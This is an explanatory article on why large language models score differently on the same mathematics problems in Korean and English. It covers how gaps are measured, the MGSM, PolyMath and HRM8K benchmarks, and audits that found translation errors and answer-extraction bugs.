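# Language gaps in the mathematical performance of large language models, with Korean as a case

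## Asking the same mathematics question in another language

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can solve a mathematics problem in English and fail the same problem in Korean. Researchers study this as a language gap, which is the difference in a model's accuracy on the same problems posed in two languages, usually expressed in percentage points.

> Minji has 3 notebooks. She buys 2 more packs with 5 notebooks in each. How many notebooks does Minji have now?

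> 민지는 공책을 3권 가지고 있습니다. 한 묶음에 5권씩 든 공책을 2묶음 더 샀습니다. 민지가 가진 공책은 모두 몇 권입니까?

The answer is 13 in both languages. The two texts share only digits and punctuation, and the digits come in a different order because the Korean gives the size of a pack before the number of packs. The second Korean sentence also has no word for "she". Problems like these, with the same content and answer in different languages, are called parallel items, and most of the research on language gaps uses large collections of them.

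A language model receives text as tokens, chunks from a fixed list that may each be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens. *Thunder-Tok* (2025), which proposes a tokeniser for Korean, gives the example of 안녕하세요 ("hello"), which a tokeniser can split into 안녕 (greeting), 하 (do) and 세요 (a polite ending). The number of tokens per unit of text, called the tokeniser's fertility, depends on both the tokeniser and the language. A short self-introduction in OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) took 27 tokens in English and 45 in Korean with the company's older tokeniser, but 24 in English and 27 in Korean with the one it introduced that year.

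A language model learns to predict the next token from training data in which English is usually the most common language. It does better at mathematics if it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, so these models first produce a reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of tokens, and then a shorter final response. The trace is often in English whatever the language of the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, removed the formulas from the output of five reasoning models and ran language-identification software on the remaining sentences. English dominated the traces throughout. Final responses were usually in the language of the question, though less often on harder problems, where the software may have counted some sentences as English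 because of stray variable names.

### Why mathematics

Mathematics is convenient for comparing languages because a program can mark the answers. The correct answer to Minji's problem is the same number in every language. Ko, Son and Choi (2025), in *Understand, Solve and Translate*, relied on this when they built HRM8K, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of 8,011 problems in parallel Korean and English versions. They took competition problems from two English collections and kept only those with numeric answers. Marking proofs would have required a second language model, which might have language gaps of its own.

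Marking software has to find the final answer in the model's reply, a step called answer extraction, and then check whether it equals the correct answer, even if the two are written differently. The checker in *Isolating the Language Shell* (Kwon, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts 1000 for 1,000 and 0.5 for ½. It also looks for the phrase that introduces an answer in any of four languages, so a model doesn't lose marks for ending a Korean solution in English.

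Law and medicine are much harder to use, because a question about tenancy or prescriptions may have one correct answer in Seoul and another in London. A model that fails such a question in Korean may lack facts about Korea rather than skill in Korean. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean questions that combine text and images, gives an idea of the size of this effect. One large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored about 13.5 points lower on 300 Korea-specific questions than on 3,166 others. All the questions were in Korean, so language cannot explain the difference. Only six of the 300 came from mathematics and statistics.

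Word problems contain some local detail. When Kwon and colleagues had a model translate grade-school problems from English, their rules had it write the name Natalia as 나탈리아 and "50 minutes" as 50분, but keep $12 as $12. The arithmetic stays the same, which is what matters for marking, but the setting is still American and the text is not quite what a Korean teacher would write.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in Korean, models have more trouble with mathematics and with correcting their own mistakes than with general tasks such as question answering. A gap in mathematics scores may therefore overstate the disadvantage of using Korean for everyday tasks.

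### Which language, exactly?

"Testing a model in Korean" can mean several things, because a test can involve up to four languages. The input language is the language of the problem, and the instruction language is that of the directions, such as "solve this and show your working". The model writes its working in the reasoning language and replies to the user in the answer language.

A problem and its instructions can be in different languages. For HRM8K, Ko and colleagues wrote the instructions in English even when the problem was in Korean, and added a last line telling the model which language to respond in. Kwon and colleagues gave both the problem and the instructions in Korean. Both groups would naturally report the result as a score "in Korean", but the models received different mixtures of text, so comparing the scores requires some caution.

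The language a model answers in can change with surprisingly little effect on accuracy. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) further trained two versions of a small reasoning model, one on English problems only and the other on English, Korean and Japanese problems. On Korean problems, the English-only version averaged 57.6% accuracy and the multilingual version 59.2%. On one of the test sets, however, the English-only version gave its final response to Korean problems in Korean 36.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the multilingual version. A Korean pupil would notice this difference immediately, but accuracy scores don't show it. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes training examples that deliberately use different languages for the working and the answer, in which the developers paired 20,000 Korean prompts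 with English working and Korean answers.

For the two languages that matter most, Ko and colleagues use a compact notation:

| Label | Language of the problem | Language of the working |
|---|---|---|
| K2K | Korean | Korean |
| K2E | Korean | English |
| E2E | English | English |

K2K and K2E differ only in the language of the working, while K2E and E2E differ only in the language of the problem. The obvious comparison, K2K with E2E, changes both, so it cannot separate their effects.

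Ko and colleagues left out the fourth combination, English problems with Korean reasoning, because models typically fail to keep up a Korean chain of reasoning when the problem is in English. That is a sensible reason, but without this combination nobody can check whether reasoning in Korean hurts performance on English problems as much as on Korean ones. A reasoning model that isn't told which language to use will usually reason in English about a Korean problem, so its ordinary "Korean" score is closer to K2E than to K2K.

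### Why Korean

Korean is a useful test case partly because a lot of Korean text is available. FineWeb-2, the largest public Korean collection that Ko and colleagues could find, holds 58 million web documents, or 95 gigabytes. Researchers disagree about Korean's resource level, meaning how much text is available for training. Kang and colleagues class it as high-resource, alongside German, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, while Ko and colleagues treat it as lower-resource than English and Chinese. Either label is defensible, but Korean has far more text than Swahili or Telugu, so a gap that persists in Korean is harder to explain by a lack of text alone.

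Korean is nonetheless very different from English. The verb comes at the end of the sentence. Small particles attached to nouns often show the roles that English shows through word order. In the first sentence about Minji, 는 marks her as the topic and 을 marks the notebooks as the object. Speakers drop the subject when it is clear from context. Counted things take a counting word, such as 권 for books, which follows the 3 and the 5 in the problem. The alphabet, Hangul, is unique to Korean and groups letters into syllable blocks. For example, 민 combines the letters ㅁ, ㅣ and ㄴ.

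English groups large numbers by the thousand and Korean by the ten thousand (만, *man*). The Korean for 350,000 is literally "thirty-five ten-thousands", and a million is "a hundred ten-thousands". Korean also has two sets of number words, a native one for hours and most objects and one of Chinese origin for minutes, money and dates, so saying 3:30 takes one of each. Most test problems avoid these differences by printing plain digits, but a price written as 3만 5천 원 (35,000 won) requires the reader to multiply and add to recover the figure.

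South Korea also has test material originally written in Korean. The College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), the national university entrance exam, has new mathematics problems every year. Each exam is named for the academic year of admission, so candidates took the 2026 CSAT in November 2025. HRM8K includes 210 questions from the CSAT and its official mock exams. More than 70% of candidates got each of these questions wrong.

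Finally, people in Korea are building models for Korean. Heo and colleagues work at NAVER AI Lab, part of the Korean internet company Naver. HAERAE, the non-profit laboratory behind HRM8K, released six small reasoning models in August 2025 that it had trained for Korean. Researchers can therefore study whether a gap shrinks when a developer tries to shrink it, which is hard to do for most of the world's languages.

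### How large is a gap of 5.8 points?

In experiments by Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 96.5% in English and 90.7% in Korean on one set of school-level problems. There are at least three reasonable ways to express the gap between those scores.

The simplest way to measure the gap is to subtract the Korean score from the English score, which gives 5.8 percentage points. Someone asking in Korean would get about six fewer right answers per hundred problems than someone asking in English.

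Another way to compare the two languages is by the ratio of error rates. The model was wrong 3.5% of the time in English and 9.3% of the time in Korean, so a Korean user sees about 2.7 times as many wrong answers.

The third measure compares odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In English the odds are 96.5 to 3.5, or about 27.6 to 1. In Korean they are 90.7 to 9.3, or about 9.8 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of about 2.8. Statisticians like this measure because it tells the same story whether one counts successes or failures. Writing *p* for the accuracy in English and *q* for the accuracy in Korean, the three are:

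- gap in points = *p* − *q*
- ratio of error rates = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)
- odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

The odds ratio equals the ratio of error rates multiplied by *p*/*q*. When both scores are close to 100%, *p*/*q* is close to 1, so the two ratios are nearly equal. At lower scores they differ more, and the three measures can give different answers about which gap is bigger. The table adds the scores of a smaller model in the same family on the same problems, and two invented pairs of scores.

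| | English | Korean | Points | Ratio of error rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 90.7% | 5.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 72.3% | 17.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Invented, mid-scale | 50.0% | 44.2% | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Invented, near the top | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The gap in points is two thirds smaller for the larger Qwen model, at 5.8 instead of 17.8, but the ratio of error rates is almost unchanged. The larger model makes far fewer mistakes in both languages, and still makes nearly three times as many in Korean. The last row shows the extreme case. As scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, the gap in points has to shrink towards zero. Anyone who looks only at points will conclude that the language problem has gone away, when Korean users may still be getting three times as many wrong answers.

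The ratios have their own weakness near 100%, because they then rest on very few problems. Kang and colleagues used 125 problems per language and averaged over three runs, so an English error rate of 3.5% amounts to between four and five wrong answers per run, against eleven or twelve in Korean. If two of the problems had a wrong answer in the marking key, and the model was therefore marked wrong on them every time in both languages, removing them would raise the ratio of error rates from 2.7 to about 4.1, but the gap in points only from 5.8 to 5.9. It is safest to publish both raw scores and the number of problems, so that readers can work out all three measures and see how fragile they are.

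### What might cause a gap

Researchers have put forward five main explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

- The model may have seen too little text in the language, which would fit the finding of *PluraMath* (2026) that a gap persists across 27 reasoning models between high-resource languages and 18 underrepresented ones.
- It may misread the problem and then solve the wrong one, an understanding failure if the error disappears once the model has a correct English version.
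- It may read the problem correctly but reason less well in the language, having learned mostly from English working.
- The tokeniser may cut the script into less useful or more numerous pieces; Kwon and colleagues found that the same worked solutions took 1.15 to 1.31 times as many tokens in Korean as in English, depending on the model.
- The test itself may be at fault, because a bad translation has changed the problem or the marking software has missed a correct answer.

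## Scores on translated benchmarks

The most direct way to measure a language gap is to give a model English problems and their translations. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* with a benchmark called Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM). To build it, they had professional translators translate the first 250 test problems of GSM8K, an English collection of grade-school word problems, into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, but not Korean.

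Few later benchmarks were translated as carefully as this one. The translators were native speakers and signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The agency sent a random sample of their work to a second translator, and also compared the texts with the output of popular translation software to check that no one had used it.

### MGSM and the models of 2022

Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Each prompt began with up to six worked examples in the language of the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning steps in that language too. The table shows some of the results and each language's share of PaLM's training text.

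| Language | Share of PaLM's training text | PaLM | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
| Spanish | 2.1% | 56.8% | 40.4% |
| Japanese | 0.38% | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| Thai | 0.04% | 52.8% | 10.8% |
| Telugu | 0.02% | 45.6% | 0.4% |
| Swahili | 0.005% | 35.2% | 11.2% |

PaLM and GPT-3 both did best in English. PaLM's gap with English ranged from 5.6 points in Spanish to 27.2 in Swahili. GPT-3 solved one of the 250 problems in Telugu.

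The amount of training text was a surprisingly poor predictor of PaLM's scores. PaLM scored 12.8 points higher in Thai than in Japanese, although it was trained on nearly ten times as much Japanese text. It averaged 44.9% across the four languages with the least text and 47.9% across the other six non-English languages. A score near 50% on 250 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between languages mean little, but the gap between Thai and Japanese is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

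Shi and colleagues gave GPT-3 fewer than six worked examples in some languages because six exceeded its token limit. Languages that the tokeniser split into many tokens therefore had fewer examples, which further complicates GPT-3's results.

MGSM became the standard test but was soon too easy for large models. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists average scores of 87.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 89.3% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. With only about two points between them, the test is of little use for comparing how well such models reason. Smaller models still had much room to improve. Ko and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It scored 90.8% on MGSM in English, 70.0% in Japanese and 18.4% in Swahili.

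*Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) uses a Korean version of MGSM alongside the original languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found errors in MGSM that caused some of the gaps researchers had measured with it.

### PolyMath

*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder set of 500 problems in 18 languages, this time including Korean. Its four difficulty levels have 125 problems each. The lowest level reuses problems from MGSM. The second level contains university exercises, entrance-exam questions and problems from easier contests, and the third draws on more selective contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The top level combines 100 olympiad problems with 25 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

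PolyMath, like MGSM, is a translated benchmark. Wang and colleagues translated all 500 problems from English versions. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* mistakenly describes the problems as reflecting the culture of each language region "rather than simple translations".

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o draft most of the translations for PolyMath. Mathematicians then listed the terms that each translation had to get right, and language experts corrected the drafts at about eight problems an hour. The team also counted the mistakes, which makes PolyMath useful for judging other benchmarks. In the Korean drafts, the experts found errors affecting the content of 5 of the 125 medium problems, 5 of the high ones and 9 of the top ones. The Japanese counts were 16, 19 and 16. At the top level, 25 of the Swahili drafts had such errors.

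The overall PolyMath score gives more weight to harder problems. If *a*₁ to *a*₄ are a model's accuracies from the lowest level to the top, then

score = (*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + 4*a*₃ + 8*a*₄) / 15

The 125 problems at the top level carry 8/15 of the weight in every score. The best models that Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6 and 52.2, with about 40% accuracy at that level.

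The medium level gives the most stable comparison for Korean. The eight reasoning models in the study averaged 64.7% in English and 62.4% in Korean, a gap of 2.3 points. Six did better in English, by up to 9.6 points, and two did better in Korean, by up to 7.2. Each model's gap is weak evidence on its own, since a single problem is worth 0.8 points and each score has a standard error of around 4.

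Some gaps were wider at the top level. Four of the eight reasoning models scored as follows:

| English | Korean | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 35.2% | 27.2% | 8.0 |
| 36.8% | 24.0% | 12.8 |
| 40.0% | 41.6% | −1.6 |
| 25.6% | 18.4% | 7.2 |

Comparing the levels can't establish that Korean matters more as the mathematics gets harder, because the levels differ in more than difficulty. Ordinary words make up 97.4% of the text at the lowest level but only about half at the other three, where the rest is formulas. Top-level problems give the model less Korean to misread, but they also require much longer solutions.

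Wang and colleagues report differences of up to 10 points between languages. That figure is likely to overstate the real gap, because the highest and lowest of 18 scores would differ even by chance. If chance alone moved each language's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 7. The comparison between English and Korean avoids this problem if the researcher chose the two languages before looking at the scores.

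### HRM8K

PolyMath has 500 problems in Korean. HRM8K, the benchmark of Ko and colleagues, has 8,011, which makes chance a much smaller worry. Ko and colleagues built it because there was so little else: KMMLU, a large Korean test of general knowledge, contained only about 100 mathematics problems. Their sources were:

| Source | Original language | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Korean Mathematical Olympiad | Korean | 730 |
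| Teacher qualification exam | Korean | 344 |
| CSAT and official mock exams | Korean | 210 |
| University mathematics olympiad | Korean | 82 |
| Junior olympiad | Korean | 62 |
| MATH (school competitions) | English | 2,885 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | English | 1,909 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | English | 1,319 |
| MMMLU (multiple-choice questions) | English | 470 |

The 1,428 problems from Korean exams and contests form a subset called KSM (Korean School Math). Ko and colleagues took screenshots of the papers, had GPT-4o transcribe them, and compared the transcriptions with the originals by hand. GPT-4o then translated the Korean problems into English and the English ones into Korean, and human reviewers removed inaccurate translations.

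If GPT-4o made content errors in 4% to 7% of its Korean drafts here, as it did in PolyMath, those reviewers had roughly 190 to 350 faulty drafts to find among the 4,794 problems from MATH and Omni-MATH. At eight problems an hour, checking the whole benchmark as closely as Wang and colleagues checked theirs would take about a thousand hours, and some errors probably remain.

Ko and colleagues also looked for contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. A model that has seen a problem before may recall the answer instead of working it out. They searched FineWeb-2, the Korean web collection, and found 149 documents from the sites that had supplied their exam papers. None contained the exact text of a KSM problem. They attribute this to the problems being inside PDF and word-processor files, which web crawls tend to miss.

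This is some reassurance about KSM, but a search for exact matches misses reworded copies, and developers rarely publish their training data. It also doesn't cover the 6,583 problems from English sources. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and a model that had memorised some of their problems would have an advantage in English that might not carry over to Korean. Its scores would then show a language gap even if it read Korean perfectly well.

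### The gap by model size

Ko and colleagues tested six models released in 2024, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and three from Meta's Llama family. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters. The table gives their scores on tests entirely in Korean (K2K) and entirely in English (E2E), and odds ratios calculated from those scores.

| Model | K2K | E2E | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
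|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.0% | 37.1% | 21.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 51.1% | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9% | 63.4% | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.3% | 21.6% | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7% | 38.6% | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.0% | 54.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |

Measured in points, Qwen's gap falls by about three quarters from the smallest model to the largest, while Llama's falls by only a third. But the smallest Llama solves so few problems in any language that its gap in points could never have been very large. The odds ratios follow a more similar pattern in the two families, falling steeply from the smallest model to the middle one and more gently after that. The largest Qwen model still has a smaller gap than the largest Llama on both measures.

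These averages weight the five subsets equally, so the 470 questions from MMMLU count as much as the 2,885 from MATH. This narrows the overall gap for the largest Qwen model, which scored almost the same in both languages on MMMLU (69.8% in Korean, 70.0% in English). Counting every problem equally would widen its overall gap from 5.5 points to about 6.9.

The length limit may also have widened the gaps. Ko and colleagues allowed each model 2,048 tokens per reply. Korean solutions use more tokens than English ones, so a model working in Korean would run out of space sooner and could lose a mark on a long olympiad problem for that reason alone.

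### What two-way translation can detect

Most multilingual benchmarks are written in English first, so translation errors affect only the other languages. A mistranslated condition in a Korean version of a GSM8K problem lowers the Korean score and widens the gap. KSM was translated from Korean into English, so errors there lower the English score and narrow the gap. If translation errors fully explained the gap, models should do better in Korean than in English on KSM.

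They don't. All six models scored higher on the English translations than on the Korean originals. The fairest comparison is between KSM and Omni-MATH, which are similarly difficult but went through translation in opposite directions:

| Model | KSM, Korean (original) | KSM, English (translated) | Omni-MATH, Korean (translated) | Omni-MATH, English (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 16.9% |
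| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 21.1% | 19.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.4% | 31.7% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 7.2% | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.8% | 17.1% | 20.4% | 24.8% |

For Qwen2.5-72B, the gap is 6.3 points on KSM and 7.7 on Omni-MATH. For Llama-3.1-70B, however, it is larger on KSM, at 5.3 points compared with 4.5 on Omni-MATH. The direction of translation made little difference to these models. The smallest Llama did better in English on KSM by only about a dozen problems out of 1,428, which could easily be due to chance.

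This is good evidence that the 2024 models had a real disadvantage in Korean. It also weakens the idea that they had simply memorised the English text, since Ko and colleagues produced the English versions of KSM themselves. (Some olympiad problems may have circulated in English before.)

The check assumes that translation makes a problem harder, but a good translation can make it easier. When GPT-4o translated the KSM problems from Korean to English, it may have smoothed awkward sentences or corrected transcription errors without flagging them. That would raise the English score on KSM and produce the same pattern. Someone would have to read the problems to find out.

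### Korean scores in 2026

On HRM8K in Korean, the best of the six models scored 57.9%. By July 2026, scores above 90% were common. The Korean company Upstage, which develops the Solar Open models, compared its new model with several others on Korean tests, including HRM8K, Ko-AIME'25 (a Korean version of the 2025 AIME), and CLIcK, which tests knowledge of Korean language and culture.

| Model | HRM8K | Ko-AIME'25 | CLIcK |
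|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.4% | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| Solar Open 2 | 92.2% | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91.3% | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90.7% | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 81.7% | 53.5% |
| Solar Open | 87.6% | 80.0% | 78.9% |

Some of the progress must have come from the harder problems. Solar Open 2 missed 7.8% of HRM8K. Even if all of those misses were in KSM, the subset of Korean exam and contest problems, the model solved at least 56% of that subset, more than twice Qwen2.5-72B's share.

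A model also doesn't need to be built for Korea to score high. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "Korean sovereign AI" that ranks first on average across Upstage's Korean tests, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat it on both mathematics tests. Solar Open 2 improved on its predecessor, which *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) introduced in January as a bilingual model for languages that AI developers have served poorly. The new model is also more than twice the size, so the improvement can't be credited to better Korean alone.

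Claude Haiku 4.5 trails Solar Open 2 by 37 points on CLIcK, which tests Korean language and culture, but by less than 2 on HRM8K. A model can evidently do much worse on questions about Korea and still solve Korean mathematics problems almost as well. CLIcK has no English version, so its scores can't measure a language gap in either subject.

HRM8K has an English version, but Upstage published only one HRM8K score for each model. If Solar Open 2 does better in English, the gap is at most 7.8 points, because no score can exceed 100%. Even a gap of half that size would mean twice as many mistakes in Korean as in English.

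HRM8K is also becoming less useful for telling strong models apart. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are 16 points apart on Ko-AIME'25 but less than 3 points apart on HRM8K.

### One lost mark, many possible causes

A model may solve a problem in English but fail it in Korean because it misread the question, reasoned less well, was given a bad translation or was marked incorrectly. Each of these lowers its score by one mark, so the causes can't be identified from the total score, even across thousands of problems.

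Comparing models of different sizes doesn't identify the cause of the gap either. Large models may have smaller gaps because they read Korean better, but they are also better at reasoning in Korean and at guessing the intended meaning of a clumsy translation. The scores alone fit any of these explanations. A faulty benchmark is the easiest explanation to test, since it only requires someone who reads both languages to check the problems one at a time.

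## Audits of translation and answer reading

In November 2025, Jan-Thorsten Peter and four colleagues at Google published an audit of MGSM, the set of 250 translated grade-school problems. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* first reports how eleven models scored on the original problems when their replies were marked with code from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

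| Model | English | French | Japanese | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.4% | 90.8% | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 86.4% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.6% | 84.4% | 86.8% | 75.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-5 apparently lost 17.6 points when the problems were in French, but only 2.4 when they were in Swahili. This is suspicious because there is far more French than Swahili to train on. French was also the worst language for five of the eleven models, which came from three competing companies. Those companies are unlikely to have all neglected French, so the test, which was the same for every model, may be at fault. The Bengali scores look odd too. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2%, while the smaller 12B version scored 74.0%.

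### Mistakes in the problems

MGSM's translators made mistakes despite the care that went into the dataset. In one problem, a seller called Artie rounds all his prices to the nearest dollar, but in the German version he rounds them up. A hypothetical price of $2.25 would become $2 in English and $3 in German.

In another problem, a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The German translation gives the discount on each additional glass. For example, four glasses would cost 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = $16 in the English version and 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = $14 in the German. A third translation dropped the word "not" from a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts. A model that reads German better is more likely to be marked wrong on these problems.

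The English originals also had faults. In one problem, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the answer key is correct only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. Other problems have two reasonable answers. In one, John orders pizza to share with his friends, "20 friends in total", and it isn't clear whether John is one of the 20. A translator may have to choose one reading, and the result can be a sensible problem whose answer differs from the key.

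### How 2.000 became 2

The marking code caused even more trouble in French. Many French speakers write two thousand as 2.000 or 2 000, and use a comma where English has a decimal point. Kaggle's code assumes English conventions. Suppose that a model ends a correct solution with "Réponse: 2.000" (an invented reply). The code then does the following:

1. It finds the word "Réponse" and keeps only the text after it. If the word is missing, the model gets no mark.
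2. It deletes all commas, since English uses them to separate thousands. This reply has none.
3. It finds every number, allowing a decimal point in each, and keeps the last one, 2.000.
4. Because the number contains a point, the code deletes the zeros at the end and then the point itself. This leaves 2.

The key has 2000, so the model loses the mark. Other French formats also fail. If the model writes 2 000, step 3 finds two numbers and keeps the second, 000. If it writes a price as 25,00, step 2 turns it into 2500.

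In Bengali, models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, and the code had no step to convert ১৮ into 18. This was the main reason for the Gemma models' low Bengali scores.

Peter and colleagues wrote simpler code that takes the last number in the reply, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and deletes any other separators. It also converts Bengali numerals. The code works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. On a test with decimal answers, it would turn 0.5 into 05, and the team warns that other tasks will need different code.

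The team tested the new code and the corrected problems separately and together:

| | Original test | New code only | New problems only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2% | 91.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |

In French, the translation and answer-reading faults were about equally serious. In Japanese, the new answer-reading code did not change GPT-5's score, and all the improvement came from correcting the problems. In Bengali, the new code alone nearly doubled Gemma's score. Two research groups could therefore give the same model the same French problems and publish scores ten points apart only because they marked the answers differently.

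### Using models to find bad problems

Checking 2,500 translations by hand is slow, so the team used model failures to choose which ones to recheck. When most of the strong models failed a translated problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again and checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. The models then tried to solve the new version. If they still failed, the team either repeated the process or rewrote the English original to remove an ambiguity. The team changed 22 of the 250 English problems and released the corrected benchmark as MGSM-Rev2.

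This procedure can't find errors that models silently correct. In one German problem, the translator wrote Thursday instead of Tuesday, which made the problem nonsensical. Most models inferred the intended meaning and answered correctly, and the team found the mistake only by reading the text. Memorization could also hide errors. MGSM has been public since 2022, and a model that has memorized the English problem may give the expected answer to a bad translation.

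More seriously, the procedure may favour the conclusion that there is no gap. If models failed a correctly translated Telugu problem because they read Telugu badly, Gemini would translate it again, perhaps in simpler words, until the models could solve it. This would remove a real language effect along with the translation errors. The procedure also almost guarantees that strong models will score close to 100% in every language, since the team kept working on a problem until those models could solve it.

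The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the changes into categories. The most common change was making the wording clearer or more precise, ahead of correcting wrong numbers and facts. Clearer wording probably helps a model most in the languages it reads worst.

However, this can't explain the whole result. The new marking code reduced GPT-5's French gap from 17.6 points to 7.6 without any change to the problems. The German mistakes are also obvious to anyone who reads both languages. Most of the French gap was almost certainly an artefact, but the corrected scores may understate any remaining gap. To find out, bilingual reviewers could check a random sample of the translations without knowing which problems the models had got wrong.

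### The gaps that remained

After both corrections, GPT-5's French gap was 1.2 points, or three problems out of 250. Its scores across all eleven languages ranged from 98.4% to 100%, and English was not the highest. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose best and worst languages were at most 2 points apart. Some smaller models still had large gaps:

| Model and language | English, corrected | Other language, corrected | Original gap | Corrected gap |
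|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 99.6% | 98.4% | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 nano, Telugu | 97.6% | 90.0% | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Japanese | 97.2% | 87.6% | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 99.6% | 81.2% | 22.0 | 18.4 |

Flaws in the test are unlikely to explain these gaps, especially as the repair procedure was more likely to shrink them than widen them. The Japanese result is the most relevant to Korean because the two languages have similar grammar. Gemma 3 12B's gap in Japanese fell by about a quarter, but the ratio of its error rates rose from 3.4 to 4.4. Faulty problems had raised both error rates, making them look more alike than they were.

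The corrected test leaves strong models almost no room to differ. It shows that GPT-5 can read a short French word problem about as well as an English one, but a gap could still appear on harder mathematics. Harder benchmarks also have faults. *PluraMath*, which extends PolyMath to 18 more languages, reports wrong answers in PolyMath's English data and translation errors in its non-English versions, even though language experts had corrected the translations.

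### What could go wrong in Korean

The original MGSM had no Korean version, so the Google audit didn't cover Korean. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) had already made a Korean version for *P-MMEval*, a collection of benchmarks in ten languages. GPT-4o translated the problems, and professional translators reviewed the results. The reviewers changed 82 of the 250 Korean translations (32.8%), compared with 27.2% of the Vietnamese, 9.2% of the Arabic and 5.6% of the Portuguese.

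The reviewers also adapted vocabulary to local usage, and some may have been keener to rewrite than others, so these figures don't mean that a third of the Korean problems were unsolvable. A much smaller share of PolyMath's Korean drafts had errors in their content. But a benchmark that uses GPT-4o's Korean translations without review probably contains at least a few problems with the wrong meaning.

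The German mistakes would be easy to make in Korean. The following examples are invented. "Round to the nearest" is 반올림 and "round up" is 올림, so dropping the first syllable would reproduce the error in Artie's problem. "Every second glass" could be translated as 두 번째 잔마다, while 두 번째 잔부터 means "from the second glass on". A reviewer reading quickly could miss either mistake because the wrong wording is also natural Korean.

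Korean uses commas and decimal points as English does, so 2.000 shouldn't cause problems, but amounts written with 만 (ten thousand) could. The table shows what Kaggle's code and the Google team's replacement would do with five ways of writing 35,000 won, assuming the answer follows the Korean word for "answer".

| Model's answer (invented) | Kaggle's code | Google's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 35000 | 35000 | 35000 |
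| 35,000원 | 35000 | 35000 |
| 3만 5,000원 | 5000 | 5000 |
| 3만 5천 원 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.5만 원 | 3.5 | 35 |

Both programs would mark the last three answers wrong, although any Korean shopkeeper would accept them.

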